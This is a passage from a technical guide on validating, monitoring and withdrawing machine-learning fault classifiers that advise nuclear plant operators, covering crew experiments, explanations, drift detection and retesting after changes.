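The leak example in the section on acceptance criteria assumed that operators succeed in 80% of cases without advice, 100% with a correct diagnosis and 50% with a wrong one. The classifier then improves their overall success rate only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If operators come to trust it more and succeed in only 20% of cases after a wrong diagnosis, this threshold rises to 75%.

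Almost any classifier in this field has an average accuracy above 75%, but it can still do harm in one group of events. Suppose it identifies only half of mild leaks correctly and classifies the rest as pump trips. With the original figures, operators would succeed in 75% of mild leaks with its advice and 80% without it.

Simulator exercises are the only practical way to measure $c$ and $w$. The IAEA report mentions an AI-based fault-detection aid that engineers tried with operating crews on a full-scope simulator. It calls the results positive but does not separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong. Cho and Lee plan to connect their 2026 display to a plant simulator and measure operators' situational awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. They would need to make the same separation, because the display could speed up wrong decisions as well as right ones.

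A suitable experiment tests crews on the same events with no advice, a correct diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis and an answer of "don't know". The wrong diagnoses should be errors that the classifier really made in testing, since crews would reject absurd ones. They should also be rare within a session, or crews will learn to distrust everything on the screen. If the true success rates are 50% and 80%, about 40 runs with wrong advice and 40 without advice are needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Runs by the same crew are not fully independent, so having a few crews repeat many events would not be enough.

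#### Displayed confidence

Chae and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis with high confidence may confuse operators and lead them into errors. The display layout can add to this risk. In Cho and Lee's display, a yellow panel shows the top diagnosis, and the alternatives with their confidence levels appear only when the operator selects it. A crew under time pressure may never open the list. Showing two candidates whenever their scores are close would take little space.

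When confidence falls below a threshold, Jang and Koo's prototype blocks its advice, sounds an alarm and switches to a safety mode. This protects against low-confidence answers, but not against an unfamiliar event that gets a high confidence score, like the inflow of water in the cooling water example. The extra alarm may also sound during a disturbance, when operators are already handling many others. A silent "no advice available" message would probably serve them better in most cases.

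#### Why a plausible explanation is not a check

Some developers add explanations to help operators judge a diagnosis. In *Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2020) used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. They applied it to a classifier built from decision trees and trained on compact-simulator data covering normal operation and 15 abnormal events. When a relief valve on the pressuriser opened, the classifier identified the event correctly, and the explanation pointed to the valve's position.

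They also compared the readings with the expected symptoms of each event. The readings matched all the symptoms of the open valve, but they also matched all the symptoms of a leak from the system that controls the volume and chemistry of the reactor coolant. For three more events, they matched 80% of the symptoms. The main screen lists only the symptoms of the diagnosed event, so an operator who saw a perfect match there would not know that another event matched equally well. A separate "Why not something else?" screen shows operators why the classifier rejected the alternatives, and that comparison should appear on the main screen.

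A correct explanation can even support a wrong diagnosis. In the cooling water loop described earlier, an offset in the tank level makes the classifier report a real pump trip as a leak. A correct explanation would list low pressure and a low tank level. Both readings are accurate and both are symptoms of a leak, so they might well convince operators. Because the explanation only shows how the classifier reached its answer, operators would still need to check the motor current to find out whether the pump is running.

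Park and colleagues' software also checks each diagnosis with a separate network for that event, which accepts or rejects it. When they gave the data from the open relief valve to the network for a safety valve event, which produces similar symptoms, the network correctly rejected them. This check is stronger evidence than an explanation, but the classifier and the checking network learned from the same simulator and could share its errors. Operators need some evidence that does not depend on the classifier's inputs or training data.

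The crew experiment can test the effect of explanations by showing crews the same wrong diagnosis with and without an explanation. If explanations make crews accept wrong diagnoses more often, the designers should change or remove them, even if operators say they like them.

### Detecting changed inputs

After the classifier is introduced, instruments drift, equipment ages and operators change how they run the plant. The IAEA report recommends checking inputs for values outside the training conditions and monitoring the data and the model's performance for gradual changes.

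A standard way to find a small, lasting shift is a cumulative sum. Let $d_t$ be the difference between a signal's average on day $t$ and its reference value at the same power level, in standard deviations of the daily averages. The software calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - 0.5)$$

and raises a flag when $S_t$ exceeds 5. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. If the daily averages are independent and normally distributed, a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises a flag after about ten days. A healthy signal raises a false flag about once in 465 days, which sounds rare until the software watches 1,000 signals and produces about two a day. The owner therefore has to use a higher limit for most signals and keep sensitive ones for those that decide between faults.

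For these signals, the size of the shift matters more than its statistical significance. Suppose the simulator and plant levels agree at first, but the level sensor in the cooling water loop then reads 0.01 lower each month. The classifier separates a pump trip from a leak at a level of 0.57, halfway between the simulated values of 0.60 and 0.54. After three months, it will start to misclassify pump trips as leaks. As with the earlier offset, the false-alarm rate will not reveal the problem. Monitoring with a limit of 0.015 on the shift would flag it after six weeks.

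Repeating the original acceptance test detects only altered software, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to the same recordings every year. Periodic tests therefore need recent plant data, such as the latest normal readings with simulated fault responses added.

### Logging disagreements

For every alarm and every real event, the log should contain the classifier's output over time, the operators' diagnosis and the cause that maintenance staff eventually found. The cause found by maintenance staff is essential because the operators and the classifier can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence once operators see the classifier's output, because it may influence their diagnosis. When an event is slow enough, operators can write down their own first diagnosis before opening the classifier's display.

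The log also shows whether operators use the tool sensibly. The IAEA report warns against relying on AI too much, which can erode expertise, and too little, which makes the tool pointless. If operators accept every diagnosis for a year, including the wrong ones, they have probably stopped checking. If they reject nearly all of them, the owner should find out whether the classifier or the training is at fault. The report suggests teaching users how the tool is likely to fail and how to recognise it, which is more useful to an operator than a course on neural networks. A joint review by operators, instrument engineers and developers is more likely to catch a decline early than a review by a software team alone.

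### When to switch the classifier off

The conditions for withdrawal should be in writing before operators see the first message. The software should stop giving advice immediately if:

- the plant enters a power level or operating mode that the tests did not cover
- live data arrive late or with gaps
- a sensor fails whose failure caused wrong diagnoses in testing
- the model file no longer matches the approved version.

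Jang and Koo plan to test their prototype's safety mode with delays, broken connections and software errors. Advice resumes only after the system has met set conditions for stability, so that the advice does not repeatedly switch on and off.

Other problems build up slowly and need a numerical trigger for a review. At the agreed limit of one false alarm a month, the chance of four or more in a month is 1.9%, so a trigger at four would cause an unnecessary review about once in four years. If the true rate rose to three a month, it would take about three months on average to reach this trigger. A trigger at five would cause fewer unnecessary reviews but take more than five months to reach. Every wrong diagnosis of a real event should lead to a review, because real events are too rare to wait for a second one.

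Withdrawing the classifier is safe only if operators can manage without it. Before the owner changes staffing or procedures around it, crews should practise handling events in which it becomes unavailable partway through, and repeat the exercise regularly afterwards. The owner can also increase reliance on the classifier one type of fault at a time. For example, the procedure for pump trips might include its diagnoses while its leak diagnoses remain optional advice.

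### Which tests to repeat after a change

Refuelling is the most regular change at a nuclear plant. In a comparison of neural network types, researchers trained networks on Borssele's rise from 30% to 100% power after a new core started on 30 September 2001. This adapts a model of normal operation to the new core. Retraining a classifier only on this data would be risky, because the start-up contains few or no faults, and retraining on normal data can change how the network separates one fault from another.

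The table proposes a minimum for common changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat before advice resumes |
|---|---|
| Replacement sensor of the same type | Connection, scaling and noise; replay of recent normal data |
| New type or location of sensor | The above; simulator comparison for that signal; all faults that depend on it; failed-sensor tests; shadow operation |
| Refuelling | Comparison of readings at each power level during start-up; shadow operation; affected fault scenarios if the core model in the simulator has changed |
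| New equipment or control settings | Simulator update and comparison; affected faults; shadow operation |
| New data system or software library | Identical outputs for stored inputs; timing; missing data |
| New threshold or persistence rule | False alarms, misses, wrong names and delays, on scenarios that played no part in choosing it |
| Retraining | Every acceptance test on new scenarios, including unknown events and failed sensors, then replay and shadow operation |

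According to the IAEA report, repeated attempts to correct a model whose performance is declining can lead to overfitting, and training an entirely new one may be better. Frequent retraining also limits the field evidence about false alarms, which applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Supporting a limit of one false alarm a month takes at least three months of data, so a developer who retrains every month will never have enough for the version in use.
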